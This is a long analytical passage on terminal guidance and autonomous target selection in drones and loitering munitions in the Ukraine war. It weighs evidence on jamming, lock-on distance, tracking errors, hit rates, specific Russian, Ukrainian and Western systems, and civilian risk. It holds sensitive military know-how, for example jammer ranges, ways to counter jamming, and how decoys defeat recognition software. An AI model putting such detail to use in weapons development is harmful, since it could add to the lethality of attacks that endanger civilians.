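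The link tends to fail near the target because armies put jammers there. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that have a radius of 200 to 300 m. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so when a drone is 10 km from its operator and 300 m from a jammer of equal power, the jamming signal arrives about 1,100 times stronger than the commands. The drone also loses height as it approaches, so a hill or the Earth's curve may block the operator's signal even without jamming.

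The same geometry suggests that the command link will often fail before the video link. The drone receives commands close to the jammer, while the operator receives video kilometers away. An operator could therefore watch a car pull up next to the target and have no way to stop the attack. A jammer near the operator could instead block the video while commands still reach the drone.

But jamming also happens outside the target area. Russian forces use powerful long-range jammers too, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that Ukraine's own jamming often interferes with its drones. In summer 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russian jammers stood along the front line and not near the targets, which made it hard to keep contact after launch, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Terminal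 guidance can't help a drone that loses its link before the operator has found a target to mark.

### From the mark to the impact

Published accounts of terminal guidance in Ukraine mostly describe the same sequence. A pilot flies the drone by hand to the target area and looks for a target on live video, often with an enlarged window in a corner of the screen. The pilot places a marker on an object and confirms. Software then compares each new camera image with the previous one to locate the object, and steers toward it. Because the camera and computer are on board, the dive can continue without a radio signal, whereas a drone without such software crashes when jamming cuts it off. According to Breaking Defense, the software covers the last 100 to 1,000 m.

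The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on warehouses near the village of Borysivka, where a surveillance drone had seen signs of a Russian drone team. Russian jammers had stopped two earlier attempts. On the third, a different pilot flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by former Google head Eric Schmidt. The navigator checked the video against a map and agreed that they had the right building, and the pilot flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost its link on the way down but kept going and hit an outside wall. The crew saw the result through another drone's camera but couldn't tell whether anyone had been hurt. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video, intercepted by Russian forces, of a Ukrainian FPV drone that also keeps diving toward its target after losing its signal.

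The operator keeps more control while the link works. In the summer of 2025, the same New York Times reporter watched a test by NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that sells a guidance module called Underdog. The pilot marked a moving SUV less than a mile away and took his hands off the controller. The drone dived at the car, and at the last moment he took over and turned it away. He repeated this for about half an hour, and the driver never evaded the drone. VGI-9, another Ukrainian system, lets the pilot make small corrections during the dive while the link holds. But CSIS also reports delays of two to three seconds between operator and drone. At 25 m/s, the drone would fly another 50 to 75 m before an abort could take effect.

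In NORDA's test, the system also offered to lock on to the van the pilot was sitting in when his cursor passed over it as the drone turned. Underdog follows what the pilot has marked, and nothing in the published account suggests that it can tell a military vehicle from any other, so the only protection against locking on to the wrong vehicle is the pilot's choice.

An FPV pilot who steers by hand in effect keeps approving the attack until impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot may have to make the whole judgment earlier, at lock-on. NORDA's first modules could take over 400 m from the target, and by summer 2025 the company put the range at 2,000 m. A longer range lets the pilot lock on before the drone reaches the jammers, but it also moves the last guaranteed human decision further from impact.

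### Following, finding again and choosing

People use "lock-on", "autonomous targeting" and "AI drone" for three functions that leave different amounts of choice to the software.

| Function | What the person approved | What the software does after the link breaks | Who chose the object it hits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following a marked object | One object on live video | Keeps the object in view and steers to it | The person |
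| Finding a marked object again | One object on live video | Searches for the best match to the object it lost | The person, if the match is correct |
| Matching a stored profile | A type of object, and usually an area | Searches, then picks something that matches | The software |

The Borysivka attack belongs in the first row. The crew chose a particular building, and losing the link meant they could no longer abort the attack, but it left no decisions to the software.

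Finding an object again is harder to classify. A tree line, smoke or a sharp turn can hide a truck for a moment, and the software must then determine which object is the same truck. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman says that the software compares camera images with examples loaded earlier and steers toward a match, without understanding the situation as an operator would. If the truck has driven into a barn and a similar one is parked outside, the best match may be a vehicle that nobody approved. The risk depends on how specific the stored image is and how close a match the software requires. Makers don't publish either, and they don't usually explain whether a drone that finds no good match breaks off, keeps searching or flies straight ahead.

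Another expert in the UNN article describes an operator who guides the drone to the target's area, where it searches for and identifies the target on its own. If the operator has already marked a particular vehicle, the drone is finding that vehicle again, but if the operator has only told it to look for tanks, the software chooses the target.

The best-documented case of software choosing a target comes from Zaporizhzhia, where a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports the conclusions of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team. The Russian crew programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, where its software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drones the team examined had no antennas. Investigators said they could read which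 types of object the software had been trained to attack because the drones' computers weren't encrypted.

Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the drones carried its Jetson Orin modules. The same module also compares the ground with stored maps for navigation, so its presence doesn't show that it chose the target. The evidence for that depends on Ukrainian officials' reading of the code. The officials have an interest in the story, but they had wreckage and software to examine, which is much more than the UN Panel reported having for the Kargu-2 in Libya.

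In Zaporizhzhia, the crew still made part of the choice by picking the gas station. The software's choice of a tank doesn't seem to have caused the deaths. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The same crash could have happened if a person had marked the tank, though a pilot with a working link might have seen the building in time.

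The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, after losing communications, the weapon would not attack targets that an operator hadn't already selected. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has since replaced that text. Following a marked object meets the 2012 requirement, but matching a profile generally doesn't. The requirement concerns only who selects the target, so a munition that nobody can abort after link loss could still meet it.

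### Forty seconds without control

Suppose a pilot locks on at 1,000 m, the drone flies at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the link breaks immediately. The drone hits 40 seconds later, by which time a person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 m/s can cover 56 m. If the pilot locks on at 500 m instead, the drone hits after 20 seconds and the person can cover 28 m.

| Distance flown without a link | Time without control | Person walking (1.4 m/s) | Car at 50 km/h |
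| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 m | 12 s | 17 m | 170 m |
| 500 m | 20 s | 28 m | 280 m |
| 1,000 m | 40 s | 56 m | 560 m |
| 2,000 m | 80 s | 112 m | 1,100 m |

The 1,000 m row is a pessimistic case for that lock-on distance, because the link may last longer. If the only jammer is a portable one beside the target with a 300 m range, the pilot could still abort during the first 700 m and would lose control only for the last 12 seconds. Faster munitions also shorten the time without control. A Switchblade 300 at 45 m/s would cover 1,000 m in 22 seconds.

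A moving target lengthens the time between the pilot's approval and impact. If a truck 1 km ahead drives away at 10 m/s (36 km/h), a drone flying at 25 m/s needs 67 seconds to catch it, and the truck travels 670 m in that time. The pilot may have approved the target on an empty road, and the drone may hit it in a village that never appeared on the screen.

A pilot can see that there are houses near a target and foresee that someone might come out, even though nobody can predict that a particular person will. When the link may fail, the pilot has to consider who could get near the target before impact, as well as who is there now. If the warhead endangers people within 20 m and there is no delay, the pilot needs to check a circle of that radius. With a 40-second delay, anyone on foot within 76 m could be inside the danger area at impact, so the area to check is 14 times as large. At 500 m,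 it is about six times as large.

The pilot also sees this larger area less clearly. A camera with a 640-pixel-wide image and a 60-degree field of view covers a width of about 1,150 m at a distance of 1,000 m, so each pixel spans 1.8 m. A truck seen from the side is about four pixels long, and a standing adult is roughly one pixel tall. Better cameras and lenses help, but CSIS found that cheap, low-resolution analog video was still widely used. Locking on earlier to get past the jamming therefore means that more people could walk into the blast and the pilot can see fewer of them.

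Pilots can usually foresee losing the link, because valuable targets often have jammers beside them and VGI-9 shows signal and interference strength on screen. A pilot who locks on to a rocket launcher at 1,000 m should therefore expect to be unable to abort.

The philosopher S. Kate Devitt argues in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) that meaningful control over a projectile depends on the time between a person's decision and its consequences, and on what could change in between. Her example is an expert archer, who waits for a lull in the wind before shooting. If a child walks into a building after the launch, she writes, people have traditionally accepted the death as terrible but not immoral, because those who fired did their best with what they knew. That defense is weaker for a drone pilot who could have flown closer. An archer can't shorten the arrow's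 flight after releasing it, but a pilot with a good link can wait until 300 m to lock on. Locking on earlier is excusable only if the link was about to fail.

Devitt also asks whether a projectile should abort by itself when it detects something new, such as the child. AeroVironment's patents describe software that breaks off an attack when the scene changes. CSIS's accounts of three Ukrainian guidance modules (VGI-9, ZIR and one from the company The Fourth Law) mention no such feature.

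### How a lock goes wrong

Tracking software can lose a target gradually. It usually keeps a small image of the target and updates it as the view changes. If some of the background gets into that image, each update can add more of it, until the software is following the ground beside the target. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet locked on to an armored vehicle, turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Something like this drift may explain the miss, but the video can't show its cause.

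A lock can also jump to a similar object nearby, which matters more for civilians. NORDA's test couldn't reveal this error because the SUV was alone. The New York Times pointed out other easy conditions, including daylight, low speeds, a clear line of sight, and no branches or power lines in the way. The company also ran the demonstration itself, with its own pilot. The test shows that the software can follow one car across open fields, but not what happens when a military truck overtakes a bus. There seem to be no published tests that count correct and mistaken locks for any of these systems.

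In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years told reporters that the technology was still "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War. Drones had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras couldn't recognize targets at 500 m. CSIS, by contrast, reported recognition at an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. Better cameras or companies' praise of their own products could explain some of the difference. The two claims may also concern different functions, since software can follow a dark patch against a pale field from too far away to identify it as a tank.

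The effect of a decoy depends on whether a person or software picks the target. If a pilot marks an inflatable tank, the software will guide the munition to it, and the mistake is the pilot's. If software searches for tanks by itself, the decoy has to fool only the software. CSIS is inconsistent on how well software recognizes decoys. Its summary says software can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive people, but its list of current problems includes decoys that confuse both algorithms and operators.

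Russia and Ukraine both disguise potential targets. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, Russia repainted its aircraft and put tires on them, the analyst Kateryna Stepanenko says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainians have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks. These measures don't prove that disguises make the software fail, but both sides consider them worth the effort.

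An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, drones with recognition software regularly missed targets that human pilots spotted. That error wastes a drone or leaves a tank intact. The opposite error, such as labeling a tractor as a tank, endangers civilians, and the officer gave no figure for it. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said that his software identifies Russian vehicles with more than 80% certainty, and he demonstrated this with a percentage beside each vehicle on a screen. Such a percentage normally measures how well the image matches what the software has learned. Only a test against known vehicles would show how often the software is right.

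### A fire-and-forget missile, or something new?

Militaries have used weapons that steer themselves to a chosen target for about eighty years. CNAS (2021) cites the SWOD-9 BAT, a radar-guided American glide bomb that attacked ships in 1945, and the heat-seeking AIM-9 air-to-air missile, which entered combat in 1958. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon's 2023 definitions give "fire and forget" weapons as an example of semi-autonomous weapons. On this view, a drone that finishes its dive after losing the link is also semi-autonomous, and forty seconds of flight without the link is not unusual, since a HARM anti-radar missile can fly for over four minutes. An article in War on the Rocks accordingly emphasizes the judgment people exercise when they authorize force, before they deploy the weapon.

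The comparison with a missile is largely right for software that only follows a marked object. The drone pilot may know more about the target than a missile crew does, having watched it on live video until lock-on. Kramer cites some experts who go further, arguing that future weapons should have to carry AI because a shell or an unguided bomb can't detect what it is about to hit.

Camera-guided munitions differ from heat-seeking and radar-guided missiles in what their seekers can follow. A heat-seeking missile made for air combat needs something like a hot engine against the sky, and a ship-hunting radar needs a large metal object at sea. These requirements exclude most civilians before anyone has to make a judgment. A camera lock will hold on almost anything that stands out in the picture, and NORDA's pilot found that it would hold on his own van. Because the weapon filters out very little,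 sparing civilians depends almost entirely on the operator's decision.

Low prices make that decision much more frequent. The Fourth Law's module costs about $50 to $100, and NORDA alone had delivered more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025. If 1% of locks went to the wrong object (an invented rate, since nobody publishes the real one), 50,000 attacks would produce 500 mistakes, while 500 missiles would produce five. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, which is enough time to learn how to operate them but hardly enough to learn when not to use them.

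Small armed drones already operate in large numbers among civilians, which was rarely true of anti-ship missiles. Human Rights Watch, citing city officials, reports that drone attacks in Kherson killed at least 30 civilians and injured 483 between May and mid-December 2024. It describes Russian forces attacking people on bicycles, in ambulances and on buses, and pilots with working video could presumably see whom they were hitting, so the figures aren't evidence of failed locks.

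Fiber-optic control is another way to counter jamming besides terminal guidance, which weakens the argument that armies must accept a dive nobody can stop. The cable carries video and commands that jammers can't block, so the operator can keep watching and still turn the drone away. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but where it is long enough, armies don't have to give up the ability to abort.

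## Has jamming in Ukraine pushed these weapons toward autonomy?

Jamming is the best-documented reason Russia and Ukraine now fit drones with terminal guidance. It is a weaker explanation for weapons that choose their own targets, which still seem rare and have other advantages for armies. The question remained open after the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh because no public record shows a jammed munition completing its attack. There is much more evidence from Ukraine, but most of it comes from interviews, manufacturers and the two armies.

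### How many attacks did jammers defeat?

A Russian counter-drone unit near Bakhmut claimed that 90% of Ukraine's FPV drones there failed to reach their targets, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*, which cited the Russian newspaper Izvestia. The unit had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and it couldn't have known how many drones Ukrainian crews launched, since some would have crashed before any Russian saw them. But Ukrainian operators gave CSIS similar numbers for its March 2025 study, saying that small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed on only 10 to 15% of missions, though highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50%.

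Neither source separates jamming from other causes of failure. EurAsian Times also mentions distance and terrain, which can break the radio link without any jamming. CSIS adds bad weather, fast-moving targets, delayed signals and the difficulty of flying an FPV drone by hand. The gap between ordinary and skilled pilots gives a rough idea of how much these other causes matter. Even if jamming caused all of a skilled pilot's 50 to 70 failures per 100 missions, an ordinary pilot facing the same jammers fails 85 to 90 times, so other causes must explain at least 15 of those failures and perhaps 40 or more. The estimate is crude because part of a pilot's skill is finding a way around the jammers.

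Jamming hasn't stopped piloted drones from doing great damage. In a War on the Rocks article skeptical of FPV drones, a writer who fought in Ukraine accepts that drones probably cause as many as 60 to 70% of the war's casualties. Ukraine makes up for low hit rates by using many drones. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews, puts Ukraine's average use in 2025 at more than 200,000 drones a month. If only one in ten hit something, that would be more than 20,000 hits a month.

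For loitering munitions in the narrower sense, the early evidence is ambiguous. Several Russian KUBs came down in Kyiv in March 2022 without exploding. Bode and Watts say the cause may have been a malfunction or Ukrainian electronic warfare. Ukraine Weapons Tracker, a social media account that collected some of the photographs of them, suspected a problem with detonation.

### Does terminal guidance raise the hit rate?

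CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, got these figures from interviews and writes that several people from different Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed on them. Nobody appears to have published launch records to support them, and companies that sell guidance modules have a reason to quote high numbers. People in a small industry may also be repeating a single estimate.

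It is unclear where the count starts. A drone with terminal guidance still has to reach the target area, and its pilot has to find something to mark, so

share of launches that hit = share that reach lock-on × share of locked-on drones that hit

If half the drones reach lock-on (an invented figure) and 75% of those hit, 37.5% of launches succeed. That is 2.5 times the 15% success rate of manually flown drones. Comparing 75% directly with 15% would overstate this as a fivefold gain. Long-range jammers along the front could easily produce this difference, because they can bring a drone down before its pilot has found a target.

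The size of the gain also depends on who flew the drones. A rate of 70 to 80% is only 1.4 to 2.7 times a skilled pilot's 30 to 50%. Ukraine had few guided drones in 2024. Commanders may have given them to their best crews, which would overstate the software's benefit, or saved them for targets protected by heavy jamming, which would understate it.

CSIS also writes that a crew often needs one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is probably the same estimate in another form rather than independent evidence, because the average number of attempts is one divided by the success rate, which gives about eight attempts at 12% and 1.3 at 75%. Hits also don't always destroy the target. Operators expect the software to hit a tank somewhere, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

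Terminal guidance almost certainly helps, since a drone that can steer itself doesn't crash the moment its link fails. To measure how much it helps, a unit would have to switch the software on for a random selection of missions, leave it off for the rest, and count every launch.

### From 0.5% to half of purchases

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. At the rate of use that Molloy reports for 2025, 10,000 drones would last about a day and a half. In March 2025, Breaking Defense reported Bondar's estimate that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year. Ukraine had not published a target, so this was one analyst's reading of its intentions.

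Public figures don't show whether Ukraine fitted half of its FPV drones with guidance modules in 2025. According to Molloy, Ukrainian companies produced 4.5 million FPV drones that year, so half would have required more than two million modules. NORDA Dynamics' 50,000 modules would cover about 1% of the drones. Other companies also sell guidance, including The Fourth Law, which has integrated its module with dozens of drone manufacturers. The true share is therefore higher, but it could still be far below half.

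Breaking Defense expected the larger purchase to bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". If guidance makes half the drones hit three or four times as often and the other half don't change, total hits rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5. The rest of the increase would have to come from building many more drones.

Russia's clearest case is the Molniya, a fixed-wing drone of foam and plywood that volunteers first built in garages. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, dates the first reports of its use to May 2024. The Russian government then paid to expand production. On the standard version, the operator marks a target and the software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, without identifying it as a tank or a truck. If the link to the operator fails, the Molniya continues its attack. According to Bondar,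 every version now in mass production has basic AI functions of this kind.

The Molniya is the strongest evidence that jamming has pushed these weapons toward autonomy, because its designers added homing specifically so that it could finish an attack after losing its signal. They built the aircraft itself as a cheap replacement for expensive loitering munitions, using parts that sanctions couldn't easily block, rather than as a response to jamming. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes both sides adding limited functions, such as terminal guidance and target lock-on, but not yet fielding drones that AI controls throughout.

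### The Lancet

ZALA Aero says it has improved the Lancet's target recognition and resistance to jamming, but it doesn't name the software or specify how much the munition does alone. The most specific public account comes from a Lancet operator who told Russian media that during the terminal phase he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job", even against fast-moving armored vehicles. Bondar infers from the similar names that the Lancet uses IRRA, software that ZALA puts on civilian drones to spot faults in energy infrastructure and the edges of fires and floods. Her inference is plausible but unproven.

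If the operator described the feature correctly, a person still chooses the target and decides when the software takes over. People also choose the target in Bondar's account of how ZALA's weapons work together. A reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, the crew there picks a target, and the station sends the coordinates and selected images to the munition.

Independent checks on Russian claims are rare. ZALA credited a Lancet with hitting a Magura V7, a fast Ukrainian sea drone, which would be impressive for automatic guidance. Ukrainian technical specialists studied the footage and told CSIS that the munition maneuvered as if a person were steering it. They work for the other side, and it is hard to infer who is steering from a flight path, but their doubts are a good reason not to treat ZALA's strike videos as proof of self-guided dives. The Lancet that swerved into a pile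 of debris in January 2024 looks more like a failure of automatic tracking, so Lancet crews may use both manual and automatic guidance.

There is no reliable hit rate for the Lancet. Russian sources reported roughly 400 launches in September 2025 but gave no count of hits and misses, and the Russian defense ministry's strike videos don't show how many others failed. The same sources reported about 2,200 launches of the twin-engine Molniya-2 that month. The 400 Lancets would cost $20 million at the commonly cited price of $50,000 each. The 2,200 Molniyas would cost $660,000 at the first model's reported price of $300 each, though the twin-engine model probably costs more. Jamming can't be the reason for the shift toward the Molniya, because both weapons reportedly have software that guides the dive.

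### The Switchblade

Bode and Watts list the Switchblade 300 and 600 among the munitions Ukraine had reportedly used by January 2023, along with the Polish Warmate, the Australian Drone40 and the American Phoenix Ghost. There seem to be no published hit rates for either Switchblade in Ukraine, with or without jamming, so their combat record does little to support or weaken the claim.

AeroVironment has since announced new radios for the Switchblade 600 and vision software that it says works when communications are degraded. Both changes would make sense as responses to jamming in Ukraine. Jamming may have sped up the company's plan for a Switchblade that selects its own targets, but it didn't create that plan, since the chief executive was already describing such a weapon in 2020, two years before Russia's full-scale invasion.

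### Weapons said to choose their own targets

CSIS concluded in March 2025 that autonomous systems had not yet appeared on the battlefield in Ukraine. In April 2026, Bondar judged that Russia had "likely" fielded one, the V2U. This small munition carries a warhead of up to 3 kg and has an estimated range of 40 to 60 km. Ukrainian specialists found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in recovered V2Us. The V2Us that came down in June and July 2025 also had modems for mobile phone networks, so an operator may have been able to direct them. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, so once a crew had launched one, nobody could approve its target or call off its attack.

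The missing modem doesn't prove that software picked the target, because a drone without a link can also fly to a place its crew chose before launch. Bondar's case for target selection therefore depends on the software and on what the drones did in flight. She reports that the V2U runs YOLOv5, an open-source program that detects objects in images, but also that it recognizes them by contrast, shape and motion without classifying them. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because YOLOv5 normally assigns each object it detects to a category. A program trained to detect only tanks would probably ignore most buses, but one that responded to anything large and moving would not.

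In a reported incident from May 2025, seven V2U drones left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. Bondar treats this as evidence of group decision-making. But V2Us that came down a month or two later still had modems, so an operator could have ordered the change. She also suggests, though she says she can't confirm it, that the drones keep formation by recognizing markings on each other's wings.

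The evidence is better for the Molniya that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, because investigators could examine the wreckage and the software. But the Russian crew had chosen the gas station, and the software only picked an object within it.

Claims about Ukrainian weapons are less specific. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. CSIS writes that a crew can load a mission to find and destroy targets within a set zone, after which the drone needs no communication, but this description includes no documented attack. An expert quoted by UNN said that software selects and recognizes targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukrainian units show on video. He may be right, but the videos can't show whether software or a person chose the target. Irina Terekh,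 chief executive of the Ukrainian long-range drone maker Fire Point, told UNN that a person should make the final decision and that her company uses both "man-in-the-loop" and "man-on-the-loop" designs.

| Weapon | Side | Evidence that software chose targets | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molniya, July 2026 | Russia | Wreckage without antennas, readable software | Ukrainian officials interpreted the software, and the Russian crew chose the gas station |
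| V2U | Russia | Onboard AI computer, no modem from October 2025 | The crew could have set the place, and the May 2025 attack came before the modem disappeared |
| Drones with a ZIR module | Ukraine | Description of the product | No documented attack |
| Unnamed long-range drones | Ukraine | An expert's view of strike videos | Videos don't show who chose |

### Ways to keep the person connected

Jamming makes autonomy unavoidable only if other remedies fail or are too expensive. The oldest remedy is to change frequency. According to Molloy, FPV drones in 2023 mostly used two bands, around 868 and 915 MHz, but by 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 MHz. If each of the old bands was 20 MHz wide (an assumption), a jammer covering the new range must spread its power over 900 MHz instead of 40, which makes its noise at any one frequency about 22 times weaker. Because radio signals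 weaken with the square of distance, the jammer's range shrinks by the square root of 22, so one that used to protect a radius of 300 m would protect only about 64 m.

Armies can respond with more jammers, or with jammers that detect which frequency a drone is using. But Molloy reports that jamming along the front is still too sparse to cover the whole range of frequencies. Many crews have also switched from analog video to digital links that hop rapidly between frequencies. One of her interviewees said radio-controlled FPV drones are still relevant.

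Two American companies had similar experiences with scouting drones. Skydio's X2 used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming cut its range and broke its link. Skydio made more than 30 visits to Ukraine while developing the X10D, which resists jamming better. Shield AI first sent its V-BAT to Ukraine in 2024, when the drone relied on frequency changes and stronger transmitters. Later that year it passed a test against seven jammers operating at once, then flew 95 km into contested territory and found a Buk air-defense battery for Ukrainian rocket artillery to hit. Software helped the aircraft work out its position without satellite navigation, but people launched the rockets. Both drones are larger and more complex than an FPV munition, so their results may not apply to a weapon that has to be cheap enough to use once.

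Software can also help a pilot get past jamming without taking over the attack. The Ukrainian VGI-9 module has a cruise control mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area. If the link returns on the far side, the pilot can search for a target and mark it as usual. But this doesn't help when the jammer is next to the target.

A relay aircraft carries the signal over hills and shortens the distance between the last transmitter and the munition. If the operator, relay and jammer all transmit at the same power, a jammer 300 m from the drone produces a signal about 1,100 times as strong as that of an operator 10 km away, but only about 11 times as strong as that of a relay 1 km away. A relay may therefore not be enough to defeat a jammer next to the target. CSIS adds that relays aren't always available or reliable, and the enemy can shoot them down.

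Satellite and mobile links work over longer distances. The Molniya-2R, a reconnaissance version, reportedly uses Starlink. Molloy describes drones with Ukrainian SIM cards that operators control through the Kyivstar and Vodafone networks, which makes Russian crews dependent on the enemy's phone network. A Molniya with better optics and a satellite link costs around $5,000, compared with about $300 for the first basic version. The optics account for part of the difference, but a guidance module costs far less, at $50 to $100.

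Fiber-optic cable is the only one of these remedies that is immune to jamming, and its main drawback is weight. Standard coated fiber weighs about 70 g per kilometer, so 10 km weighs 0.7 kg without the spool. A typical single-use FPV drone carries at most 1.5 kg of explosive. A cable long enough for the Molniya-2's maximum range of 80 km would weigh more than 5 kg, probably at least as much as the aircraft's warhead. Bondar makes the same comparison and concludes that onboard guidance gives the Molniya similar resistance to jamming while preserving its range, battery life and explosive charge.

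Molloy lists both fiber-optic spools and terminal guidance as responses to jamming, but there seem to be no reliable public figures for the share of drones using each. A crew attacking a bunker 8 km away can often use fiber-optic cable and keep the ability to abort. At 40 km, cable is much harder to use, and terminal guidance becomes attractive partly because it is light and cheap.

### The Swedish test

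In January 2026, a small drone flew over a test range in Sweden, found several objects, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The flight was part of a loitering munition program run by BAE Systems Bofors, a Swedish arms manufacturer, and used software from the startup Scaleout Systems. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that no person took part in the selection or the strike.

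Before the flight, people set the mission's limits, including a map. Someone pressed a button to start the flight, and a pilot stood by but didn't intervene. Despite the preset limits and the standby pilot, no person selected the vehicle, so under the US definitions the drone was operating as an autonomous weapon system. It dropped its explosive instead of diving, so the test didn't show the kind of attack a loitering munition normally makes.

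Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* adds that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. It also describes a demonstration in Karlskoga, which it treats as separate, where the drone flew at around 20 m/s. At that speed, the drone would cover at most 6.4 km in 320 seconds, far less than a Harpy can cover in a nine-hour search.

In the Karlskoga demonstration, the drone ran a small object-detection program on a computer that hobbyists can buy. It had no sensor to measure distance and could instead estimate it from the object's size in the picture:

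distance = focal length × real size of the object ÷ size of the object in the image

The focal length and the image size are in pixels. The software has to assume the object's real size from how it classifies the object. If it misclassifies a 4 m car as a 7 m armored vehicle, it places the car at 1.75 times its true distance. The drone may correct this as it gets closer, but at long range a recognition error also causes a position error.

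According to TechRadar, the drone was connected throughout the test, so the test didn't show how it would behave if a jammer cut the link, including whether it would continue, circle or land. Scaleout presents the system as resistant to jamming, and Tom's Hardware writes that the mission needed no communication. In a later demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, Scaleout cut the connection to a computer on the ground, which went on analyzing images. That supports the claim about the software, but the computer wasn't flying or carrying a weapon.

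A single strike can't establish an error rate. The published accounts don't mention whether the objects included decoys or civilian vehicles, and since the pilot never intervened, they don't show how late an intervention would have worked. BAE's release about the event doesn't mention the strike, so the details come mainly from Scaleout. Tom's Hardware reports no NATO order and no use in combat.

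### Pilots, distance and numbers

UNN describes electronic warfare as "one of the main drivers" of autonomous systems. The Ukrainian officers and officials whom CSIS interviewed gave a broader goal, to replace soldiers in direct combat with machines, because Russia has many more people. Remote control can achieve part of this. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of remotely controlled ground robots and FPV drones. For this goal, autonomy becomes necessary only when there are too few people to steer the machines.

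Shorter training is another motive for autonomy. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in a day or less, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes far more practice. An army that loses pilots, or recruits faster than it can train them, would want terminal guidance even without jamming. Terminal guidance would also help an army attack moving vehicles, because software on the drone isn't affected by video delay.

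Distance is another reason to automate the final approach. The Fourth Law told CSIS that guidance for fixed-wing drones would add 48 to 96 km to their reach, because a drone that can finish its attack alone doesn't need a link once it drops below the radio horizon. But long range doesn't always require software to make the final approach. Ukraine's Lyutyi attacks refineries more than 1,250 km away, and CSIS reports that operators steer the last part of the flight mainly by hand. Ukrainian officials wouldn't explain how operators keep the link at that distance.

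A drone that sends no signals is also harder to find. UNN reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said AI can make Russian strike drones less visible to Ukrainian electronic intelligence. Russia's Rubicon drone units hunt the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian crews depend on. Changing frequency doesn't protect an antenna from physical attack, but a munition that needs less contact with its crew gives the enemy fewer transmissions to trace.

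Large attacks are another motive for autonomy, since one pilot can steer only one FPV drone at a time. Armies and companies already wanted swarms of cooperating drones before the full-scale war. In 2021, the Russian company Kronshtadt advertised an aircraft that would direct up to ten smaller ones and reassign their tasks in flight. Bondar found no sign that anyone had used it in combat. CSIS reported in 2025 that Ukraine had tried swarms only in small experiments.

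The Molniya-2R suggests that jamming is not the only motive for onboard software. Russian engineers gave it both a satellite connection and a more powerful onboard computer, even though a better link should reduce the need for software to counter jamming.

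## Does a person's approval keep civilians safe?

Fiber-optic cable and better radios can keep an operator connected to a munition until impact. The connection protects civilians only if the operator can recognize them, has time to react and wants to spare them. Around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, Russian drone pilots with working video have repeatedly attacked people who were plainly civilians.

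### What a person is supposed to add

Those who want a human to approve every strike expect that human to recognize civilians, judge the context, notice changes and, if necessary, refuse.

Lawful targets are hardest to recognize when they are people. Bode and Watts point out that an armored fighting vehicle is unlikely to be in civilian use, so its appearance is strong evidence that it is a lawful target. A person's appearance is weaker evidence, because soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are no longer lawful targets, and a farmer may carry a tool that looks like a rifle from above. Operators may face this judgment often, because 14 of the 24 munitions in the catalogue have target profiles for people and makers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. There seem to be no published tests of how often operators correctly identify people on a munition's video.

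Context matters because many objects become military targets only through their location or use. An operator can work out that a line of vans is probably carrying evacuees, but only if someone has passed on the news that a village is evacuating. Recognition software compares only the vans' appearance with the examples it was given.

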